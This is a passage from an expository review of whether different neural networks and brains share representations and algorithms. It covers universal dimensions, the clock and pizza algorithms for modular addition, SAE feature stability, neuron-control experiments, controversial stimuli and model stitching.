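The dimensions that models share seem to concern meaning more than appearance. For each of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues summarised the similarities between object images with 50 dimensions, then asked people to label what the images that scored highest on a dimension had in common. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared concept, such as animals or food, with or without a similar appearance. People could not interpret any pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions.

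But model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's own geometry as universal ones did. This is compatible with Chen and Bonner's result, because they measured which dimensions make a network resemble the brain, and a dimension can strongly affect a network's geometry without a counterpart in the visual cortex. The convergence was also far from complete. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically reached 0.84 on the same scale.

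### The structure of the world

One explanation for a shared core is that all the models learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues support this with a proof for an idealised case. It concerns contrastive learners, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Such a model does best when the inner product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

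PMI(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)].

If umbrellas make up 10% of all observations but 50% of the observations near rain, their PMI with rain is log 5, or 1.61. Suppose one model learns from photographs and another from words, and every event produces exactly one photograph and one word. The frequencies are then the same in both modalities, so the PMI of umbrellas and rain is 1.61 in both. Every other pair of events also has the same PMI in both modalities, so the two models end up with the same kernel apart from a constant.

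In a real example, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occurred near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represented the colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive differences between colours.

The proof relies heavily on the one-to-one match between events and observations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption already makes the PMI table identical in every modality. Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and a photograph cannot easily convey a belief in free speech, to use Huh and colleagues' own example. They expect models to align only as far as their inputs share information. But if missing information were the only obstacle, alignment should have kept improving as Koepke and colleagues lengthened the captions, unless the extra words added little information.

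There is also disagreement about how much the result implies about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings. The modest one is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, and the stronger one is that they are recovering the structure of reality. The evidence so far supports at most the modest reading, because researchers have measured agreement between models, which alone does not show that the models are right.

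Even if the proof applied exactly, it would determine the kernel but not how a model computes it. A lookup table that stored one vector for each observation could satisfy the equation, and so could a deep network that computed each vector from edges, textures and shapes. Their kernels would be identical, but they would share no processing steps.

### Shared data and objectives

The PMI values in the proof come from the training data, so models with similar data should converge even if the data misrepresent the world. For example, if nearly every photograph of a cow in several training sets also shows grass, networks trained on them may all place cows close to grass because of how people photograph cows.

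*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) investigates whether overlap in data and overlap in tasks each cause similarity. The researchers could vary tasks while keeping data fixed, because the same example can have different labels. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite this work as showing that both kinds of overlap cause similarity.

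Other comparisons give mixed results. In Mahner and colleagues' study, a network trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for networks of the same design trained on varied objects. But training on a much larger version of the same image collection made no detectable difference. In a preliminary test by Chen and Bonner, networks trained on faces, places, objects or complex scenes still had some strongly shared dimensions. Overlapping training data therefore can't fully explain the shared dimensions, unless very general properties of photographs count as overlap.

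The training objective had a clearer effect. Mahner and colleagues compared networks that had the same architecture and data but were trained on different visual tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometric or low-level tasks. The type of task explained about 60% of the variance in universality within this group, though the researchers conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality across all their models.

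Researchers also choose objectives for similar reasons. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many designers want AI systems to reason and perform like people, which could push the systems towards human-like representations even if other forms of intelligence are possible. Convergence among popular models is therefore weak evidence about what every capable system would learn.

Networks trained on the same data with the same objective can also compute their outputs differently. If shape and texture both predict the label, one network can learn to use shape and another texture. Their representational geometries can still match, as those of the planted-pixel and normal networks did.

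### Shared architecture

Similar architectures can make representations similar before any learning. Usama and Chang gave 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 language models, all of them transformers. Untrained versions of the models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained versions. These are raw CKA scores, but the share of neighbours that models had in common also fell with training, from 0.592 to 0.435. Chance accounts for less than 0.01 of either share.

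They infer that training drives models apart and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data statistics. The first conclusion fits their results, at least for this comparison. But it doesn't contradict the Platonic trend, because models could move apart early in training and then converge as they become more capable.

The second conclusion is less secure, because similar scores before and after training can have different sources. Untrained vision networks also have shared dimensions, but Chen and Bonner found that these mainly reflect simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. In one late layer, the RSA score between the 100 most universal dimensions and the meanings of image captions was 0.37 for trained networks and 0.05 for a comparison set from untrained ones. So, at least in vision, learning replaces much of what the architecture provides before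 training.

Studies that directly compare architectures disagree. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models that process text from left to right than between any of them and a model that reads in both directions, but mKNN did not separate the bidirectional model from the others. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks that predict how a scene will change converged if they used transformers for vision, but differed from one that used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

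In contrast, Mahner and colleagues found no significant effect of architecture on universality among 64 networks trained on the same task. But their data were compatible with architecture explaining anywhere from 0% to 29% of the variance. A moderate effect of architecture would fit all three studies.

A shared architecture limits which operations a model can use, but the weights determine what those operations compute. Training the same architecture on different tasks can produce very different computations.

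Usama and Chang also found that similarity depends on the stage of processing. They divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as evidence that the models represent the input similarly but then reason differently. Some of the drop may simply reflect differences in how the models divide text into tokens, since late layers prepare the next token.

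Mathematics may be the best case for a link between convergence and computation. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.89 on mathematics problems that most models solved and 0.76 on those that most failed. The pattern reversed in science and on common misconceptions. They suggest that arithmetic allows only a few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones, but they proposed this after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing. Sun and Toneva's sorting and counting programs show that even an exact task can allow more than one method.

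## Whether similar models contain the same circuits

To find out whether two networks use the same method, researchers have to trace how the activity in one layer produces the activity in the next. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, looks for *features*, which are directions in a layer's activity that track some property of the input, and *circuits*, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim now known as universality.

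"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports finding units that detect curves in four vision networks with different designs, along with units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, but it calls this evidence anecdotal. For stronger evidence, according to the paper, researchers would first have to rule out features that are merely correlated, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs. Then they would have to show that the same pattern of weights connects the matching features in each network.

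Universality can mean that networks have the same features, that the same circuits connect those features, or that the networks follow the same algorithm. Two networks can have the same features but combine them differently, or follow the same algorithm with different circuits. *What, Where, and How* (2026) criticises earlier work for mostly treating universality as a single yes-or-no question, and finds that the answer depends on which part of universality is examined.

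### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a useful test because researchers can write down the possible algorithms. Adding modulo 12 means dividing the sum by 12 and keeping only the remainder, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The networks usually learned to represent the numbers as points on circles.

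Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one way to add with such circles, now called the clock algorithm. With 12 numbers, it works like this:

1. Place each number on the circle, 30° per step. The number 10 is at 300°, with coordinates (0.50, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).
2. Add the angles using the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β. This gives (0.87, 0.50), the point at 30°.
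3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its point and this one. The answer 1 scores 1, 2 scores 0.87 and 7 scores −1, so the network answers 1.

Step 2 multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A standard transformer can multiply using attention, which mixes information from different positions in amounts that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with fixed attention, and found that it used a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm:

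1. Place the numbers on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. This gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at an angle of 15°.
3. Double the angle, which gives 30°.
4. Score the answers as before, but multiply every score by the midpoint's distance from the centre, here 0.26.

The doubling is needed because the midpoint lies either at half the total angle or directly opposite, and doubling makes these two cases coincide. It requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and units with a threshold at 0 can compute those easily. If w is the angle per step, the scores for answer c are

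clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is 0, which happens when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre of the circle, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10.

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes. In one pizza network, a step was 3/59 of a turn on one circle, 17/59 on another and 44/59 on a third. For two numbers that are 10 apart, the extra factor is 0.03 on the first circle, 0.93 on the second and 0.13 on the third, so the network can still identify the answer from the second circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for some differences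 between the two numbers. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Another test compares how a small change to each of the two points affects the scores. The effects are the same in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the points, but in the clock algorithm each effect depends on where the other point is. The average cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the standard one.

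How similar the two algorithms look depends heavily on which stages we compare. Suppose each uses one circle and we run both on every pair of numbers. Their initial representations are identical, so linear CKA between them is 1. CKA is 0 between the clock's angle sum and the pizza's midpoint, because for any given first number, the angle sum is spread evenly around the circle as the second number varies. After the pizza algorithm doubles the angle, CKA with the angle sum rises to 8/π², or about 0.81. Reporting only the highest-scoring pair of layers would give a score of 1, because it would compare the one stage that the two algorithms share.

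### One algorithm or two

Later work disputes that trained networks differ as much as these formulas do. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied groups of hidden units that respond to the same circle. In the first hidden layer, a unit's summed input is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ determine which values of a and b the unit responds to most strongly. They prove that if φ = ψ for every unit, the group's activity depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza algorithm, and forms a disc. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the group keeps the two points separate and its activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In neither case does it form the clock's circle.

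Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group, and the activity formed a disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, with φ and ψ usually close to equal whether attention was fixed or learned. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

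This is good evidence against a pure clock at that stage, and it is stronger than a high similarity score because it includes a formula for what each unit computes. But Zhong and colleagues' tests still distinguish the networks, so the networks must differ in some way that the shared disc does not capture.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) look for similarity at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem about remainders into smaller ones. For example, to find 8 + 9 modulo 12, we can divide the sum, 17, by 3 and by 4, which leaves remainders of 2 and 1. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 5, so 5 is the answer.

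This doesn't work directly for 59, which is prime, but each circle can roughly narrow down the answer. On the circle with steps of 3/59, moving 20 steps makes just over one full turn, so an answer that is 20 too high scores 0.99, almost as much as the correct answer's 1. But it scores 0.08 on the circle with steps of 17/59 and 0.86 on the one with steps of 44/59, for a total of 1.94, compared with 3 for the correct answer.

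McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza networks both follow this template, as do simpler networks without attention. They prove that the number of circles needed for a clear margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew the same way. In many networks, they replaced the hidden units with fitted sine waves and kept 100% accuracy. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies, which also fits the template.

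Whether the clock and the pizza are the same therefore depends on the level of description.

| Description | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|
| Adds modulo 59 | Same |
| Combines approximate answers from several circles | Same |
| Combines two points on one circle | Different: one multiplies coordinates, the other averages points and doubles the angle |
| Uses particular circles and units | Can differ even between two pizza networks |

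A more abstract description covers more networks, so it may rule out little. The template in the second row is still informative, because it excludes a lookup table and correctly predicts how the number of circles grows. But it doesn't predict that a pizza network left with one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers. That prediction requires the description in the third row. Zhong and colleagues checked the hidden layer's output for every input and established that the layer doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) goes into more detail by investigating how the layer does this.

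### Neurons and features that recur

Nobody can write down the full algorithm of a language model, so researchers compare parts of different models. The simplest parts to compare are single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained from different random starting weights (seeds). Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs.

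Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five such models through training. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of that model's layer. A neuron counted as universal if the difference exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% early in training to 5.7% later. The later share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

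Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions much more than switching off all the others. This suggests that the universal neurons matter most, but switching off about 95% of the neurons had surprisingly little effect, and the result needs replicating.

Single neurons may be the wrong parts to compare. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures by rewriting a layer's activity h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

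h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + z₃e₃ + …

Each direction e is a feature, and z is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum is close to h even though almost every z is 0 for any given input.

The features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same network with the same data but different starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Because both autoencoders were trained on the same network, the mismatch comes from the method. Two networks could therefore seem to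 have different features even if their features were identical.

Other estimates vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found that only 1.1–3.9% of features matched across seeds when a match required each feature to be the other's nearest neighbour. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another autoencoder about 75% of the time on average. The matching rule alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches when they required one-to-one pairs. The studies also used different networks and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap decreases with larger dictionaries and increases with longer training.

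Most features in the GPT-2 study reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

Individual unstable features rarely reappear, but together they cover much the same part of the activity space in every run, so they are not just noise. For example, suppose one dictionary has three features at right angles and another has a feature that points equally along all three. That feature's cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58, so it has no match, although the first dictionary can reproduce it exactly by combining them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes the related claim that features in separately trained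 networks correspond after a rotation but do not lie along the same directions. If so, CKA would detect the correspondence, but comparisons of single neurons would miss it.

### Recurring heads and circuits

In a transformer, each layer has several attention heads, and each head controls how much every word draws on the words before it. Many known circuits consist mainly of these heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small transformer designs, most of them 50 times from different random seeds. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another network. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity between matched heads was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

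Heads in the middle layers were also the least like other heads in their own layer. This may explain part of the dip, because when all the heads in a layer behave alike, any of them is a good match. A baseline using a non-matching head from the same layer would show how much of the stability is specific to individual heads.

An optimiser with a different form of weight decay made heads much more stable in the deeper networks and hardly changed how well the networks predicted text. This fits the results for linear networks, where penalties on the weights restrict which of many equivalent solutions a network learns. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. But they measured the stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine similarity of attention patterns, so the two results are not directly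 comparable.

The best-known recurring circuit continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a document and "Ada" appears again, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. One attention head adds information to each word about the word before it. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses this information to find the word that followed "Ada" earlier. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites work showing that circuits for two different tasks reuse induction heads, but describes the overall evidence on circuit universality as mixed.

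Different models can solve the same task with different circuits. For example, a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". According to work that Sun and Toneva cite, the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The larger Pythia models use more components, but they seem to use the same algorithm as the smaller ones.

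Comparing circuits part by part can exaggerate the differences between models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeated an automated circuit search on the same model with different inputs. Of the connections specific to one type of input, 87–89% appeared in only one of three searches, while 60–82% of those common to all five types appeared every time. These common connections alone gave the correct answer 72–107% of the probability that the full circuit gave it. Researchers should therefore conclude that two models work differently only if the models' circuits differ more than the circuits found by repeated searches of one model.

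### Equivalence without writing the algorithm down

Sun and Toneva propose a way to test whether two networks follow the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They call an algorithmic explanation of a network an *interpretation*, and a network that fits it an *implementation*. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. They compare whole sets of implementations because a circuit can fit several interpretations, and several circuits can fit the same one.

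Their procedure estimates this from samples:

1. For each network, find the parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task, and change or remove some of them to make new versions. These should have the same interpretation as the original.
2. Pick two versions of the first network and one of the second. Record a 1 if the two versions of the first network have representations at least as similar to each other as to the second network's version, and a 0 otherwise. Similarity here means how well each set of representations predicts the other linearly.
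3. Do the same with the roles of the networks reversed.
4. Repeat n times and add up the results to get s. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If two networks have the same interpretation, versions of the same network are more similar than versions of different networks in about half of the comparisons, so s/n is about 1 and congruity is near 1. If versions of the same network are always more similar, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. For example, if they are more similar in 190 of 200 comparisons, s is 190 and n is 100, so congruity is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1.

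This test separated the sorting programs from the counting programs. Sun and Toneva also applied it to the John and Mary task, using models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. These results agree with the circuits that earlier researchers had found, although two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with versions of GPT-2. But models in a family also have similar designs and training data, which could make their representations alike even if their circuits differed. A better test would include two models from the same family that use different circuits.

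Another experiment compared different tasks in GPT-2. Congruity between naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next token was 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher when the next token was a closing bracket or end-of-sentence punctuation, which Sun and Toneva had expected to depend mostly on grammar.

They also prove how interpretations and representations are related. Let D be the distance between two interpretations and R the distance between the two networks' representations. Leaving out terms for approximation errors and differences in output,

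R / (L + 1) ≤ D ≤ R + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how far apart two implementations of the same interpretation can be, and L is how sharply representations can change when the circuit changes slightly. If κ₁ and κ₂ are both 0.3, the interpretations can be 0.6 apart even when the representations are identical. Similar representations are therefore strong evidence of a shared interpretation only if the interpretation is detailed enough to keep κ₁ and κ₂ small, and very different representations are strong evidence of different interpretations only if L is small.

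Researchers don't have to name the algorithm to use the method, but they still have to find the circuit to know which parts they can safely change. The proofs also assume that the representations contain whatever the distance between implementations measures. That distance compares internal states on the inputs chosen for the task, so congruity depends on the stimulus set, as RSA and CKA scores do.

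## Tests that intervene

Even a complete record of a system's activity can fit two hypotheses about its mechanism equally well. Suppose two coin sorters each have a sprung pan that measures weight and a widening slot that measures diameter, but only the pan controls the bins in the first machine and only the slot controls them in the second. With ordinary coins, both machines give the same readings and sort correctly, so every similarity score between them is perfect. Pressing down on the pan as a cent lands reveals the difference, because only the first machine then sends the cent to the wrong bin.

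Researchers can intervene on the input or on an internal state. Changing the input shows which of its features drive the internal state, and changing that state shows whether later stages use it.

### Driving neurons with synthesised images

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted a vision network to the responses of neurons in area V4 to ordinary images, then used it to generate images that it predicted would activate chosen neurons very strongly. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, the target neurons were about 40% more active for these images than for natural ones. For most of the neurons tested, the researchers could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbours. But the model predicted the size of the responses less well for synthetic images, with about 54% accuracy compared with nearly 90% for natural ones.

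Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, set a harder test, in which the model has to produce a graded series of responses:

1. Record from face-selective patches of a macaque's IT cortex while the animal views 800 natural images, and fit a linear regression from a network to each recording site.
2. Take ten other natural images. Adjust each one until the fitted model predicts a chosen response, and repeat this for 11 levels, from suppression to strong activation.
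3. Show the adjusted images to the same monkey the next day, and correlate the measured responses with the intended ones.

The researchers compared a standard ResNet-50, a common vision network, with a "robust" version that had undergone adversarial training. The two predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but they differed greatly in control. These are the average correlations at the five most reliable sites in each monkey:

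| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The images in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggest why. The robust network mostly strengthened object contours, such as face-like curves, while the standard one mostly changed textures, such as fur. The researchers also made images for which one network predicted strong firing and the other suppression. *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli* (Wang, 2025) reports that the neurons' responses matched the robust network's predictions in both directions.

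A larger study tested ten networks with recordings from V3, V4 and the front part of IT in five macaques. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports that most of the networks predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones controlled neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. In October 2026, the Kempner Institute described the 11 target firing rates as extending far beyond a neuron's usual range, so a model has to extrapolate as well as interpolate.

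Good control is stronger evidence than good prediction, because the model has to predict correctly how the response changes when a particular feature of the image changes. Prince and colleagues argue that the method also tests how a network computes those features, since it uses every layer to design the images. But the adjustments depend only on how the predicted response changes with each pixel, so two networks that compute the same response through different steps would design the same images and control the neuron equally well. The method can therefore rule out a model with the wrong tuning but cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the right tuning.

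### Why prediction and control come apart

*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can predict brain responses well but control them badly. Prediction depends on the weighted sum w · x, where x is the features of a natural image and w is the fitted weights. Designing an image to control the response means moving its features along w, including in directions where natural images hardly vary.

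Suppose a neuron's response equals x₁, the amount of some broad shape in an image, and x₁ has variance 1 across natural images. A fine texture, x₂, has variance 0.01 and doesn't affect the neuron. If a regression incorrectly gives x₂ a weight of 2, the model predicts x₁ + 2x₂. The error has variance 2² × 0.01 = 0.04, so R² is still 0.96.

Now we use the model to find the smallest change that should raise the response by 1. That change is 0.2 in shape and 0.4 in texture, for a predicted rise of 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. The neuron doesn't respond to texture, so its response rises by only 0.2. The change in texture is also four times the standard deviation in natural images, which is why such images look unnatural.

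Low-variance features are prone to this error. In ordinary regression with n images and noise of variance σ², the error in the weight of a component with variance λ has a variance of about

σ² / (nλ).

Multiplying a component's squared weight error by its variance, λ, gives its contribution to the prediction error, which is σ²/n whatever λ is. A component with a hundredth of another's variance therefore adds the same amount to the prediction error, but its squared weight error is a hundred times as large. A ridge penalty reduces the weight errors, though researchers usually choose its strength for prediction rather than control.

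The theory also explains why some models that fail to control neurons can still predict which images from other models will succeed. If a better model produces an image that raises the shape by 1 and leaves the texture unchanged, our flawed model correctly predicts that the response will rise by 1.

So poor control doesn't necessarily mean a network has the wrong features. It may have the right ones, but the regression may have estimated their weights badly from too few images. The control experiments compare networks together with their fitted mappings, and the standard ResNet-50 might do better if its mapping were fitted to more images or if the synthesised images had to stay close to natural ones. Until someone tries this, the results are better evidence against the network and mapping together than against the network itself.

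A related test needs no new recordings. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, measured how far a tiny change δ to an image x can move a model's predicted response r:

s = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, where the size of δ is at most ε.

For a linear model, s is ε times the length of w. In our example, s is about 2.2ε for the flawed model and ε for the neuron. McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted 14 standard networks, along with robust versions of ResNet-50, to fMRI from areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The models had similar accuracy but differed greatly in sensitivity, and the robust ones were the most stable. Changes that disrupted one standard model often had little effect on another, so the models' predictions depended on different details of the images.

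This is good evidence that equally accurate models differ, but weaker evidence about which model is more like the brain, because nobody scanned people while they viewed the altered images. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that changes too small for people to see should barely affect the brain's response, which is plausible but untested here.

### Images on which models disagree

If two models make the same prediction for an image, showing that image to a person or an animal cannot tell us which model is right. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of how matching predictions can hide a difference in mechanism. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, and it might still agree with people on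 nearly every ordinary photograph.

Their solution is to search for images on which models disagree. Suppose we want an image that model A sees as a 3 and model B sees as a 7. If p_A(3) is the probability A gives to the presence of a 3, the score to maximise is

min{p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3)}.

If A gives 0.95 to a 3 and 0.10 to a 7, while B gives 0.90 to a 7 and 0.15 to a 3, the four values are 0.95, 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, 0.90 and 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The score is the smallest of these, 0.85, so it is high only when each model gives a high value to its own digit and a low value to the other. Starting from random noise, the researchers adjusted the pixels to raise this score, and counted an image as controversial if it reached 0.75.

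They did this for every pair of nine models of handwritten-digit recognition, then showed 720 of the images and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each digit was to be present. The model that best predicted the ratings was generative. It had a separate model of how each digit varies, and classified an image by how well each digit's model accounted for it. Most of the others were discriminative, meaning they learned only to assign labels. People often saw no digit at all in images on which two discriminative models disagreed, which counts against both models.

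The researchers tested other explanations for the generative model's advantage. The model had a separate network for each digit, but splitting a discriminative model into ten networks did not make it more like people. Using features from a network trained on natural photographs didn't close the gap either. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, an interview published by the Zuckerman Institute in August 2026, Kriegeskorte concludes that generative computations play an important role in visual recognition. The experiment supports this, but no model fully explained the ratings, so even the best of the nine could still work differently from human recognition. Kriegeskorte says that he and his colleagues usually find that all their current models are wrong.

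A newer study, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), controls the comparison better because its models share an architecture. Guo, Schütt and colleagues trained six versions of VGG-16 on different tasks or images. One learned to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting that had produced a computer-generated face. Others learned to identify faces, reconstruct them or classify objects. In the behavioral task, 864 people arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked.

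No two models differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgements of randomly chosen, front-facing synthetic faces. On controversial pairs, the networks trained to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces did worse than the other four. Networks trained on the same two tasks with real photographs did better, so the training images mattered as well as the task.

The ranking also depended on the test faces. A network trained on real photographs to identify people was among the weaker models on random synthetic faces in varied poses, but it beat the other five on random photorealistic faces. A win on one controversial set therefore doesn't show which model is most like human vision in general. The scores also need careful interpretation, because some models must fail on these images. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) uses accuracy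 on such images to compare models rather than as an absolute benchmark.

### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Control experiments and controversial images change what goes into a system. Model stitching instead changes what one of its stages receives. Researchers run an image x through the first layers of network A, pass the activity through a small trainable map S, and feed the result into the remaining layers of network B:

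output = back_B(S(front_A(x))).

They keep both networks fixed and train only S. If the combined network is about as accurate as B, B's later layers can evidently use the output of A's early layers. For example, if A represents our four coloured shapes as the corners of a square and B uses the same square rotated by 45 degrees, S only has to rotate the activity.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), later work found that networks trained on the same task under different settings can be stitched with little loss of accuracy, which seemed to show that all successful networks learn functionally similar representations. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large general-purpose vision models can also be stitched reliably with suitable training.

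However, layers at very different depths often stitched well, which makes some of the successes suspicious. *Model Stitching* (2023) predicted that each layer would be interchangeable with only a few nearby ones, but accuracy stayed high over much longer distances when a later layer fed an earlier position. We would expect this if S needs to pass on little more than the answer, because a late layer already separates the categories and S can turn each category into activity that B's remaining layers will classify correctly.

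*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) confirmed that the test can be easy to pass. Stitching succeeded between networks with very different biases, between networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data, and even with clustered random noise. To see how noise could pass, suppose we make ten tight clusters of random numbers and assign each to a digit. As long as the ten centres are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any ten points, including typical activity in B for the digits 0 to 9. B then classifies every cluster as its assigned digit, although the noise contains no information about strokes or curves.

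Almudévar and Ortega show that training S with the usual classification loss is equivalent to minimising the usable information about the answer that B's representation has and A's lacks. A perfect result thus means that A provides everything about the answer that B does, in a form the chosen kind of map can extract. It doesn't establish the reverse, since A might also carry information that B has lost. Of the six claims about similarity, stitching tests the claim that the same information is available, and only for information relevant to one task.

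The result also depends on how S is trained. If S only has to produce correct answers, it can put B into states that no image would normally cause. Training S to reproduce B's own activity for the same image is stricter, and *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* cites earlier work that found this more reliable for comparing representations. But it also makes stitching more like linear predictivity, and so more exposed to the problem of correlated features.

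S can even learn a shortcut that neither network uses. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) tested this by adding pixel patterns that predicted an image's category but were absent from the networks' training data. Standard stitching exploited the patterns. The paper attributes such failures to ignoring each network's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the network's activity the same, and proposes a version of stitching that accounts for them. That version was much less affected by the patterns and could distinguish between networks that relied on different cues.

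### Brain activity inside a network

Stitching can also connect brain recordings to a network. In 2022, Sexton and Love used a linear map to replace the activity in one layer of a vision network with recorded brain activity, then checked whether the network still recognised the objects. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, compare this study with one by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, and treat both as attempts to go beyond similarity scores.

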